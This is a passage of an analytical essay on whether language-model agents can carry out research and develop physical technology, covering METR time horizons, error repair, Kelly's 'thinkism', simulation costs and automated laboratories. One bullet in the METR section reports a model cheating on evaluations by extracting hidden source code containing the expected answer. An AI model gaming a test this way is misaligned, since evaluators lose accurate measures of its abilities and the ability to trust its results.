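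*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data* agrees with sceptics that developers could scale language models a thousandfold without the models developing agency, and that such models would never invent whole new fields on their own. But it warns that a researcher might add a "tiny tweak" to a language model with a scaffold and get a very different kind of system, while still thinking of it as just a language model. One commenter replied that a model might replace human researchers without much ability to plan within a single run, because it could plan in written text. That commenter gave about a 15% chance that AI would automate research while its individual runs remained this weak at planning, and another thought the chance was much higher.

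Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, go further and argue that a single model will not be enough at any size. They propose many specialised agents, with a router that sends each task to the right one. In their derivation, a single model's error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/D), where N is the amount of training data and D is the number of dimensions of the whole problem. The specialised agents' error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where d is the smaller number of dimensions in the most complex single task. If D is 100 and d is 10, a thousandfold increase in data cuts the single model's error by about 7% and the specialised agents' error by about half.

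Most of this advantage comes from assuming that the single learner has to cover the entire space as if the problem had no structure, and that the router makes almost no mistakes. A network that learns the structure during training, as the Othello model learned the board, would avoid much of the penalty. So the derivation is a good argument for structure, but it doesn't show that engineers have to supply it.

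### Tools that advise and agents that act

This dispute predates language models. In a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation that studied risks from advanced AI, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell proposed that developers could build "tool AI" instead of agents. His example was Google Maps, which works out and displays a route for the user to drive. A tool and an agent might both calculate which action would best serve some goal, but the tool would explain the result to a person, whereas the agent would carry out the action.

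Karnofsky was writing about safety, but his tool is almost exactly the system that P3 describes. Only the tool's last step has to change to make it a system that acts.

Gwern Branwen replied in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people would make this change because agents are more useful. One reason is speed. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and the model needs half a minute for each. An agent finishes in 50 minutes, but if a person spends five minutes reading and approving every step, it takes more than nine hours. The other reason is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which experiment to run or which data to look at next, while a tool can use only what its users give it.

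Practice at OpenAI has moved in the direction Branwen expected. Before June 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for less total time than its people worked. By mid-August, agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of a later OpenAI report, gives 5.7 agent-days per researcher each day by October, and says that more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once by the middle of that month. A researcher running that many agents cannot read and approve every step they take.

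However, people still make the larger decisions. OpenAI says its staff set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up only a minimal share of what its agents write. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions. So Karnofsky's division of labour still holds for whole projects, although it has largely disappeared from the individual steps.

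### How errors add up

A loop gives a model many chances to go wrong. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and one mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. LeCun similarly argued in his 2024 interview with Fridman that each new token has some chance of leading an answer off course, so the chance that the answer stays sensible falls exponentially with its length.

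The calculation assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, the rate of harmful errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to about 90%.

| Share of errors repaired | 100 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.7% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 8% | 0.7% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 61% | 37% |

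Repairing nine errors in ten lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate, even if the model makes mistakes as often as before. Error repair seems to explain much of the growth in the length of tasks agents can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's measure, attributes that growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

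An agent's ability to repair its errors depends on the observations it gets back. In the averaging task, the tests revealed both errors within seconds, and the agent could replace the faulty code with no lasting harm. If the six tests had not included an empty file, the second error would have stayed in the program. An agent also can't repair an error that destroys something, such as the only copy of a file.

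### METR's time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. METR times people with relevant skills on the tasks, then has each model attempt each task about eight times. It fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and the horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%. Because the horizon refers to human working time, an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

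By this measure, GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. For GPT-5, from 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's original figure of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR put Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, at 16 hours or more, but regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks it used. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026), so the highest figures were partly guesses about longer tasks that METR had barely tested.

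The horizon is much shorter if the agent has to succeed more often. At 80% success, GPT-5's horizon was only 25 minutes. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives 4 hours for Mythos Preview. If the chance of failure were the same for each minute of task length, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. For GPT-5 it was less than a fifth. This suggests that the model fails some fairly short tasks for reasons that have little to do with their length.

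Reliability across repeated attempts shows a similar pattern. According to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions on a spreadsheet analysis test correctly in all five attempts. Its average score on a single attempt must have been between 62.5% and 91%, depending on how concentrated the failures were in a few hard questions. Someone who needs the right figure for a budget would still have to check the model's answer.

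There are also problems with the measurements themselves:

- Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive but doesn't explain away the more recent growth.
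- When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had run in its standard scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) reported that the measured horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated such attempts.
- Long tasks are expensive to calibrate. Having two specialists complete each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of their time and could easily cost more than a million dollars, as *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out.

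On 20 November 2026, METR published new results on longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete, measured in human working time, doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates.

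A doubling every 3.6 months is about tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post about METR's previous update, found the same rate and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. These figures don't show a slowdown yet, but the predicted period has another year left.

### Work that is harder to check

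Software can check the answers to most of METR's original tasks, so they resemble the exercises developers train models on. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that recent progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautions that it may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

METR's November results include some tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, METR rated the evaluations that Claude Opus 5.5 designed as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for those from a year earlier. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are too few of these tasks to establish a trend.

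Large programming projects can suit agents well if there are good ways to check the work. One example is porting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The old version shows what the new one should do in almost any situation. Bun's tests are mostly written in JavaScript and its close relative TypeScript, so they can also check the Rust version. A port takes a lot of work, but it is much less open-ended than deciding what program to write.

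Research is closer to what the input-output argument is about. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that an agent can complete the loop of writing code, running it and reading the results without producing research that specialists accept.

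OpenAI has published the most data on agents in everyday research. In September, it reported that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours. Its November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that the rate at which agents succeed on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of 2 to 4 hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of 4 to 8 hours.

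Success in the November data also varied greatly with the kind of work:

| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

These figures are rough. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI system to judge success and excluded cases with uncertain outcomes. The company also warns that researchers may delegate different tasks as the agents improve, so the rates aren't directly comparable over time. Still, the figures are more informative than another benchmark because they come from work that people needed done.

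iXBT reports that OpenAI asked its researchers where the ideas behind its latest models had come from. Specialists in safety and in the later stages of training said that people had come up with all the main ideas. Some specialists in pre-training had developed solutions together with an agent, and one said that an agent had supplied important ideas.

Ramez Naam, a writer and investor, uses company data of this kind to argue that the best-known charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do. After adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, he calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates that extend METR's trend are roughly 6 and 9 hours, or 41 and 33 times as high.

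Part of this gap comes from how people measure time. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster. If the companies' estimates assume such an expert, the remaining gap is about three- or fourfold. An 80% horizon is also sensitive to bad tasks. If a fifth of requests were impossible, no model could reach 80% on tasks of any length, so the size of Naam's adjustment matters a lot. His figures support the claim that benchmarks overstate the models' abilities, but the factor of 33 or 41 is probably too high.

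Even the pessimistic figures are enough to refute P3 in its general form, because an agent that completes a third of its half-day tasks without help is doing more than making suggestions. Sceptics can still question agents' reliability and judgment. Both have been improving, but much faster for work that software can check.

Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks inside a computer. A failed software test takes seconds, costs almost nothing and leaves the previous version intact. A furnace run takes ten hours, uses up the powder, and may produce a result that only a specialist can interpret. At one run per step, 100 steps would take about six weeks. The same three lines would describe the loop for the furnace, but mistakes would take much longer to show up and the agent could undo far fewer of them.

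## Whether new technology can be worked out without experiments

An agent that needed 100 furnace runs to develop a cathode would finish much sooner if better reasoning cut that to ten. With good enough reasoning, perhaps it would need no runs at all. P2, the premise that open-ended goals require physical iteration, rules this out. If P2 is wrong, a model without a laboratory could work out new technology by reasoning alone, and people would only have to build it.

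### "Thinkism" and a reply

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, defended something close to P2 in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium. He was answering people who expected an AI smarter than humans to transform the world within days. In one scenario he quotes, the AI takes a few hours to work out how artificial proteins fold, then orders some from online laboratories. Two days later it receives parts that assemble themselves into a tiny machine for building better machines. Kelly argues that such stories assume intelligence alone can solve problems, a belief he calls "thinkism".

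Kelly's main examples are ageing and nuclear fusion. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading every scientific paper and thinking hard, because the papers don't contain the necessary data. He says an AI also couldn't produce a working fusion reactor within a day by thinking about past nuclear experiments, and that physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He also argues that experiments on living things take time however fast the AI thinks, but this is a point about how quickly research can go, not about whether it needs experiments.

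The collider example overstates the need for experiments. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 by reasoning from existing theory, and they knew roughly how it would behave before a collider detected it in 2012. But some rival theories had no Higgs boson, and physicists could not tell by reasoning alone which theory was right.

*The Thinkism Fallacy*, a later post on The Technium, argues more moderately that people need data, experience and persistence as well as intelligence to solve problems.

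*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, argues that better thinkers need less data than he supposes. The ancient Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, yet as far as anyone knows, nobody flew in one until 1783. People had lenses for more than 2,000 years before anyone saw a cell through one. The reply also mentions a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits.

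The participants in the Napoleon example had seen Napoleon before, and picking one person out of a million familiar ones takes only about 20 bits. They could not have named a stranger from a similar picture, however clever they were. So the amount of data needed to reach a conclusion depends on how many possibilities earlier knowledge has left open.

*Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand. It could also run many at once, as existing machines do when they test 1,536 chemicals at a time, using 23 nanolitres of each. The reply mostly agrees with Kelly that somebody must still do physical experiments to verify models, but it disputes how many are necessary and how long they take.

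### What practice adds

Thane Ruthenis argues against P2 more directly in *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Ruthenis argues that the actions most likely to achieve a goal depend only on the goal and the rules that determine what happens in the environment. On this view, practice is useful because it reveals those rules, and somebody who already knows them has nothing more to learn from it.

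Ruthenis's example is tic-tac-toe. A newcomer who hears the rules can see that the centre is a good first move without first losing a hundred games. Four of the eight winning lines pass through the centre, compared with three through each corner and two through each of the other squares. He admits that this reasoning gives a good move rather than a complete strategy, and that trying things out is often the easiest way to discover how an environment works.

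Someone who knows the rules of an environment may still find it hard to work out their consequences. AlphaZero had the complete rules of chess but needed millions of practice games. This does little to weaken Ruthenis's argument, because AlphaZero played those games inside a computer, and anyone who knows an environment's rules can try to build a simulator and practise there.

Several readers replied that people experiment precisely because they lack the structure. A chemist working on a new cathode, for example, isn't given its rules. One commenter said that no intelligence could play an unfamiliar pinball table expertly from a photograph alone, because the picture wouldn't show the wear on the bumpers or the slight unevenness of the surface. The same commenter thought a clever player could avoid thousands of practice games by rolling the ball over every part of the table from several directions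 and filming it.

Ruthenis answered that experiments can be small and indirect. He said engineers could, in principle, learn all the relevant physics from tests that don't involve rockets and then build a rocket that works the first time. He conceded that this would usually cost far more than building prototypes. He also said that if sensors can reveal the structure of the pinball table, nobody needs to practise on it.

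This greatly narrows the dispute. Scanning a table is still a physical measurement, which a model couldn't make without equipment. Ruthenis's argument refutes the idea that people must practise the finished task, but it doesn't remove the need for new data.

Small-scale tests also have limits. In the Saturn V engine, the destructive interaction between the flame and the chamber's acoustics depended partly on the chamber's size, much as the pitch of an organ pipe depends on its length. A scaled-down engine would have had different acoustics, and engineers didn't understand the interaction well enough to correct for the difference.

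### What AlphaFold learned from

Ruthenis also argues that existing data often contain more information than people have extracted. His example is AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. According to chaotropy, the best predictions in the field's blind assessment stayed near 40% accuracy until AlphaFold approached 60%. Its second version passed 90%, the threshold at which biologists consider a structure solved. AlphaFold has since predicted the shapes of almost all 200 million known proteins.

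DeepMind used data that were already available, so Ruthenis is right that people had missed something in them. Part of the information was in the genetic sequences of related species. If two parts of a protein touch when it folds, a mutation in one tends to occur with a matching mutation in the other. AlphaFold uses these patterns.

AlphaFold learned from decades of laboratory measurements. Crystallographers had worked out protein structures one at a time, and a single structure could take years. Assessors could score AlphaFold's predictions fairly because laboratories had measured some structures but not yet published them. Without measured structures, a program with the same design would have had no correct examples to learn from.

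AlphaFold therefore shows what a good model can do when it has dense measurements of a field. No comparable dataset exists for how cathode materials age. Even in biology, a protein's shape isn't enough to predict how a drug that binds to it will affect a patient, so researchers often use AlphaFold to choose experiments rather than to avoid them.

### How many experiments reasoning can save

Suppose existing data narrow the options to 1,024 cathode recipes, exactly one of which works, and each is equally likely to be the one. A chemist who picks a recipe without testing it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success. Making and testing the recipes one at a time takes about 512 tests on average, because each failed test rules out only one recipe.

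A better experiment rules out half of the remaining recipes. For example, if half of them contain a particular additive, the experiment might show whether that additive stabilises the crystal. The first such test leaves 512 recipes and the next leaves 256. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, ten perfect tests are enough to find the right one.

No plan with fewer yes-or-no tests can always find the recipe. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and picking one recipe out of 1,024 takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. If each test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, it carries at most

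1 − [0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9)] ≈ 0.53 bits

and the chemist needs at least 10/0.53, or about 19 tests.

| Method | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| Guess without testing | None, but the guess is right once in 1,024 times |
| Test one recipe at a time | About 512 on average |
| Halve the possibilities with perfect tests | 10 |
| Halve the possibilities with tests that are 90% reliable | At least about 19 |

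Good reasoning can cut the number of experiments from 512 to 10, which is close to the reduction that *Think Twice* expected from a higher intelligence. It can't cut the number from 10 to zero, because the data in this example don't favor one recipe over another. Reasoning can replace the last experiments only where existing data already determine the answer.

In real research, nobody knows how many possibilities the data leave. A chemist who sees 1,024 possibilities may have overlooked a pattern that rules out all but eight, and someone who noticed the pattern would need only three tests. Ruthenis in effect expects the true number to be close to one for much new technology. That expectation was right for the shapes of natural proteins but probably would have been wrong for the Saturn V engine, although a defender of the view can always say that the engineers missed something.

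The example also leaves out several things that can reduce the number of tests or rounds:

- Many instruments return a number instead of a yes or no. A measurement that reliably distinguishes 32 levels carries up to five bits, so two of them might be enough.
- A machine that handles 1,536 samples at once could test every recipe in a single round. That would be a great many experiments but no iteration, since no test would depend on the result of an earlier one.
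- Often more than one design works. Engineers don't build trial versions of an ordinary bridge, because other people have measured the strength of steel and some extra steel covers the remaining uncertainty.

### The cost of simulating chemistry

If scientists know the laws that govern a cathode, a computer could perhaps test all 1,024 recipes without a furnace. In a 2017 restatement of his argument, Kelly replied that a simulation can run faster than the thing it represents only because it leaves something out. That is often harmless, as when astronomers predict an eclipse centuries ahead without simulating the Moon's craters. But in chemistry it is much harder to know what can safely be left out.

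The main equation, Schrödinger's, has been known since 1926. It describes how electrons behave, and electrons determine most of a material's properties. But an exact calculation is very large because it has to include every possible arrangement of all the electrons together. If the computer divides space into ten points in each direction, one electron has 10³, or 1,000, possible positions. Two electrons have 10⁶ possible arrangements, and N electrons have 10³ᴺ. The smallest unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons and therefore 10⁸⁴ arrangements, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

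Physicists avoid this by using approximations. The most popular, density functional theory (DFT), keeps track of how densely the electrons fill each region instead of every joint arrangement. It has to estimate how the electrons affect one another, and a better estimate takes more computing. The cost of a simple version grows with the cube of the number of electrons, while the cost of GW, a more accurate method, grows with the fourth power. If a computer needs one minute for 100 electrons with the simple version and 100 minutes with GW, the times grow like this:

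| Electrons | Simple DFT | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Even GW is not exact. One standard test is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material can't have. It affects the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell absorbs. Simple DFT often gets it wrong by a factor of two. In 2006, van Schilfgaarde, Kotani and Faleev used a full version of GW that was much more accurate but still off by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. Such errors matter little if a chemist uses the calculation to choose ten materials out of thousands and then makes all ten, but they matter a great deal if the first material has to work.

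In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal rejects the idea that better theory could make experiments unnecessary in this field. Machine learning can speed up some of the calculations, but a model trained only on approximate results will tend to repeat their errors. Quantum computers may eventually solve some of these problems much more accurately.

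However, even if an exact calculation takes too much computation, a faster approximation might be good enough. Protein folding also looked hopeless to calculate from basic physics, but AlphaFold succeeded by using regularities in the proteins that evolution had produced. Stephen Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that many systems have no general shortcut, so people and AI can find out what such a system does only by carrying out all the steps. He adds that these systems still contain pockets where shortcuts exist, and that these pockets make science possible. Nobody can say in advance whether such shortcuts exist for the properties that matter in a new cathode.

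Simulation also requires a correct description of the object. A real piece of silicon has impurities and defects, and its band gap depends on them. The first cathode powder in the GPT-3.5 project contained impurities that the team had not identified, so even a perfect solution of Schrödinger's equation would have described a different powder.

### Pinball and other chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until they change the outcome completely. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) shows how quickly this can happen. It considers an ideal ball that bounces without friction among three round bumpers, each 2 cm in radius, with 5 cm gaps between them.

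Suppose that a forecast puts the ball a tiny distance d from its true path. The ball then strikes the curved bumper at a slightly different point, where the surface faces in a slightly different direction. The difference in angle is at least d/R. The bounce doubles it, so after the ball crosses the gap, the forecast is wrong by at least

d × 2L/R = 5d

After 12 bounces the error is about 244 million times as large. An initial error the width of an atom grows to 2.4 cm, too large to predict whether the ball will hit the next bumper. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from preparing the ball much more precisely than to an atom's width, so more intelligence would not help. Better instruments don't help much. Someone who knew the starting position to a thousandth of a millimetre could predict about six bounces, and 10,000 times the precision would add about six more.

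chaotropy ran a similar test with film of a real double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another. Equations fitted to the recordings followed the real pendulum for a median of 0.91 seconds. Two simulated pendulums whose starting positions the camera could hardly have told apart stayed together for 1.40 seconds. A perfect model might therefore gain about half a second. After that, only a more precise measurement would help, and a tenfold improvement would add about one second.

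AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* concludes that chaotic systems offer diminishing returns to intelligence, although scientists can often predict their average behaviour. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that this kind of argument applies equally to people, who still make plans that work. Skilled pinball players mostly avoid the bumpers, as Heninger notes. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp, where its path is predictable. A reader of the AI Impacts essay made the same point about the weather, saying that people not only forecast it but also prepare for whatever comes.

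These replies seem right about technology. A well-designed aircraft flies safely through turbulence although nobody can predict each gust. Plans that depend on a long series of events going exactly as predicted fail in chaotic systems, but that doesn't show that every new invention needs trial and error. It is a better reason to equip machines with sensors so that they can correct their course while they run, as a pilot does on every flight after the engineers have finished developing the aircraft.

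### The diamondoid debate

The most concrete arguments about whether experiments are needed concern molecular nanotechnology, the proposal to build things atom by atom. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group of scientists who worked on the idea from the early 2000s, describes a factory that might fit on a desk and turn natural gas or propane into atomically precise products made of diamondoid, a class of strong materials with a structure like diamond's. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later described a scenario in which a superintelligent AI invents such technology and uses it almost at once, which leaves little time for failed experiments.

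titotal looked into what happened when people tried to build it. The group hoped to place atoms under programmed control, and to do so on a large scale, by 2023. It planned to sell factories by 2030. Nearly all its published work was theoretical. One paper modelled the most basic step, in which a tool puts a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and then withdraws. In the simulations, the pair attached itself to the surface easily but tended to come away again with the tool. A tool with germanium atoms near its tip failed four times out of five, and one with silicon atoms failed every time. A later paper, based on a more advanced simulation, claimed that the germanium tool worked every time, which titotal finds hard to believe.

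Only an experiment could show which simulation was right. Philip Moriarty's team at the University of Nottingham took on the laboratory work, but gave up on diamond after ten months with only a few poor images of its surface. Their microscope senses a surface with an extremely fine tip, which easily loses its shape. On silicon, researchers can restore the tip by pushing it gently into the sample. Diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Without clear images, they couldn't have told whether the carbon atoms had landed in the right place. The team then turned to silicon, where it used the tip to flip a tiny mechanical switch.

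titotal describes this as a practical problem that theorists can easily miss. Yet it may not have been impossible to foresee. In a 2004 debate, before he joined the project, Moriarty had warned that finding a good tip took a lot of time and patience and that molecules often stuck to it permanently. An AI that knew what he knew might have started with silicon. But he had learned this from failed experiments, which seldom appear in scientific papers.

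One commenter objected that we can infer little about a superintelligence from these human difficulties. It might notice patterns in existing data that people have missed, invent better approximations, or stick to designs that are easy to predict. The commenter also suggested that it could email a laboratory for well-chosen data, but that would still be an experiment, carried out by someone else.

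Another commenter proposed a thought experiment in which 10,000 of the best engineers and scientists are immortal, have perfect memories, and can think about the problem for a billion years. They have limited computing power and can run no interesting experiments. The commenter thought they had perhaps a 40% chance of inventing the technology. A third participant, who runs a company that is trying to build it, thought they had no chance. He or she compared the task to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back, which a billion years of thought would not help with. The participant also argued that many models might fit the published results, some of which are wrong, and that the engineers would have no way to tell which model to trust.

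The comparison with the fingers is unfair, because the engineers would have a great deal of evidence about chemistry but none about the fingers. The 40% estimate has little support either. Its author suggested that the same team could reinvent nearly all modern technology from the books of 1900 and plenty of film from that time, if it over-engineered everything. That is plausible for aeroplanes, where large safety margins can make up for ignorance, but much less so for transistors, which need crystals far purer than anyone could make or measure in 1900.

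The engineers' best hope would be to build molecular factories using materials they already understood, so they wouldn't have to predict how diamond surfaces behave. Nobody has shown whether this is possible.

### Mathematics, software and the border with physics

Mathematicians and programmers don't need a laboratory to check their work. As chaotropy points out, a proof must follow from its axioms and a program must follow the rules of its language, and people have written down both the axioms and the rules. This meets Ruthenis's condition that the structure is already known. Mathematicians still try special cases to see whether an idea looks promising, but they can do so on paper or on a computer.

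Most AI development doesn't require physical experiments. Kelly's restatement includes inventing smarter minds among the problems that thinking alone can't solve. He is right that researchers have to experiment, but most of their experiments consist of training and testing models on computers. These require chips and electricity, but not a new physical measurement for every idea.

Some engineering can be done partly in simulation but still needs physical tests. Chip designers simulate a new processor in detail before a factory makes one. They can rely on the simulation because the factory has already measured how its transistors behave, but the first chips still often have faults. Similarly, software that controls a furnace can pass every test on a simulated furnace and then ruin the first real batch.

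### What remains of P2

As a claim about all open-ended goals, P2 is false, because mathematics and software are exceptions. A narrower premise survives:

**P2, revised.** Developing a new physical technology requires new physical measurements unless existing data and feasible calculations are enough to identify a working design. It also requires physical iteration if one round of measurements would not be enough.

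This still covers most of the cases sceptics care about, including new cathodes, rocket engines and drugs. It doesn't set a fixed number of measurements, so a better reasoner may need far fewer than people do. It also doesn't require the planner to carry out the measurements. A language model could choose the ten tests that find the right recipe among 1,024 and leave a machine or a technician to run them.

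## Language models in laboratories and robots

For work inside a computer, coding agents have already refuted P3, the premise that an input-output model can only suggest steps. Laboratories are a harder test because people have to build, stock and repair them, and "an AI ran the experiment" may mean only that the AI picked the ingredients. To compare projects fairly, we have to ask of each one who set the goal, who designed the experiments, who or what moved the material, who measured the result, who decided what to try next, and how many rounds there were.

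### Early automated laboratories

Machines ran their own experiments well before language models could help. Adam, a robot that studied yeast, formed hypotheses, chose experiments to test them, carried them out and interpreted the results. *Representation of research hypotheses* reports that Adam had three robotic arms, three incubators and a freezer, and could start about 1,000 experiments a day. *Automating the practice of science* calls Adam the first fully automated machine to discover new scientific knowledge, because it identified which genes encode certain yeast enzymes, which nobody had known. Adam's successor, Eve, found that triclosan, an ingredient in some toothpastes, might help against malaria. But Adam relied on background knowledge of yeast that people had given it, and nobody could have asked it in plain English to work on something else.

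Coscientist, a system that Boiko and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published in 2023, used GPT-4, a general language model, to plan and run chemistry experiments. The chemists asked it to carry out two reactions that join carbon atoms. It looked up the chemistry online, worked out the quantities and wrote a program for a robot that dispenses liquids. The first program contained a wrong command for the heating unit, so the system consulted the manual and corrected it. The reactions gave the intended products. People still carried plates between machines, and the reactions were standard textbook chemistry.

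The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, needed less human help. Its robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and took them to an X-ray instrument. Models trained on published recipes proposed how to make each material, and a planning program chose another recipe if the first failed. In 2023, the A-Lab's developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. The next year, Leeman and colleagues re-examined the products and concluded that the A-Lab hadn't discovered any new materials. They found the automatic analysis of the X-ray patterns unreliable. The predictions had also assumed that each element occupies its own positions in a crystal, but elements often share positions in real powders. Many of the "new" compounds were probably known compounds with shared positions. The A-Lab's leaders replied that they had wanted to show what an autonomous laboratory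 could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the patterns more carefully.

Nobody disputed that the robots had made the powders, but measurement was the weak point. Measurement matters more in a closed loop than in an ordinary laboratory. If the software misinterprets one result, it bases the next experiment on that error, and no one may notice for days.

### GPT-5 and a protein laboratory

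Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe a much larger project with a modern language model. They connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston that belongs to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. People set the goal, which was to minimise the cost per gram of a fluorescent test protein. The protein was made outside living cells, in a mixture of lysate (the contents of broken-up bacteria), DNA that encodes the protein, and many salts, sugars and other chemicals.

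In each round, GPT-5 designed plates with 384 tiny wells, which held 78 different mixtures in four copies each. Software rejected any design that the robots couldn't carry out. The robots then dispensed the liquids, usually kept the plates warm for 20 hours, and measured how brightly each well glowed, which showed how much protein it had made. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notebook entries about them and designed the next round. The six rounds took place over six months and covered about 29,500 mixtures on 480 plates.

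The best mixture cost $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the previous record, a fall of 40%. The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of mixture divided by the protein it yields:

- Previous record: $1,676 per litre ÷ 2.4 grams per litre = $698 per gram
- GPT-5 project: about $1,283 per litre ÷ 3.04 grams per litre = $422 per gram

Not all of the saving was due to GPT-5. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the earlier mixture. Every standard reaction in the new project contained 25% lysate instead of 30%, and about 40% less DNA. The methods section lists both amounts as fixed settings, so GPT-5 apparently didn't choose them. If the yield and everything else had stayed the same, these two changes would have lowered the cost to about $560 per gram, achieving half of the total saving. But less lysate normally produces less protein, and the new mixtures produced more, so the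 choice of the other ingredients was an achievement even though they cost little.

People also improved the process between rounds. After early results varied too much between copies of the same mixture, they changed the stock liquids and tested them by hand. They also bought ingredients GPT-5 had recommended. Before the fourth round, they switched to a different DNA design and improved how they prepared the lysate. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis software, more detailed measurements and the paper describing the previous record. Performance jumped in that round, but nobody can say how much of the jump came from the model because so much changed at once.

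The best evidence for GPT-5's own contribution is that, before it had seen that paper, it recommended several of the ingredients that were critical to the earlier record, including ribose and cheaper building blocks for RNA. However, the project compared its results with the earlier record and not with those of a conventional optimisation program using the same robots. It therefore shows that a language model can direct a long series of experiments, but not whether a conventional program would have done as well.

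Only two of the 480 plates GPT-5 designed were fundamentally flawed. In one, the volumes added up to more than the intended reaction volume. In the other, a unit conversion error left every well with only two sugars, so the plate produced no protein. Software checks helped keep the number of flawed plates low, and the team tightened these checks after the first mistake.

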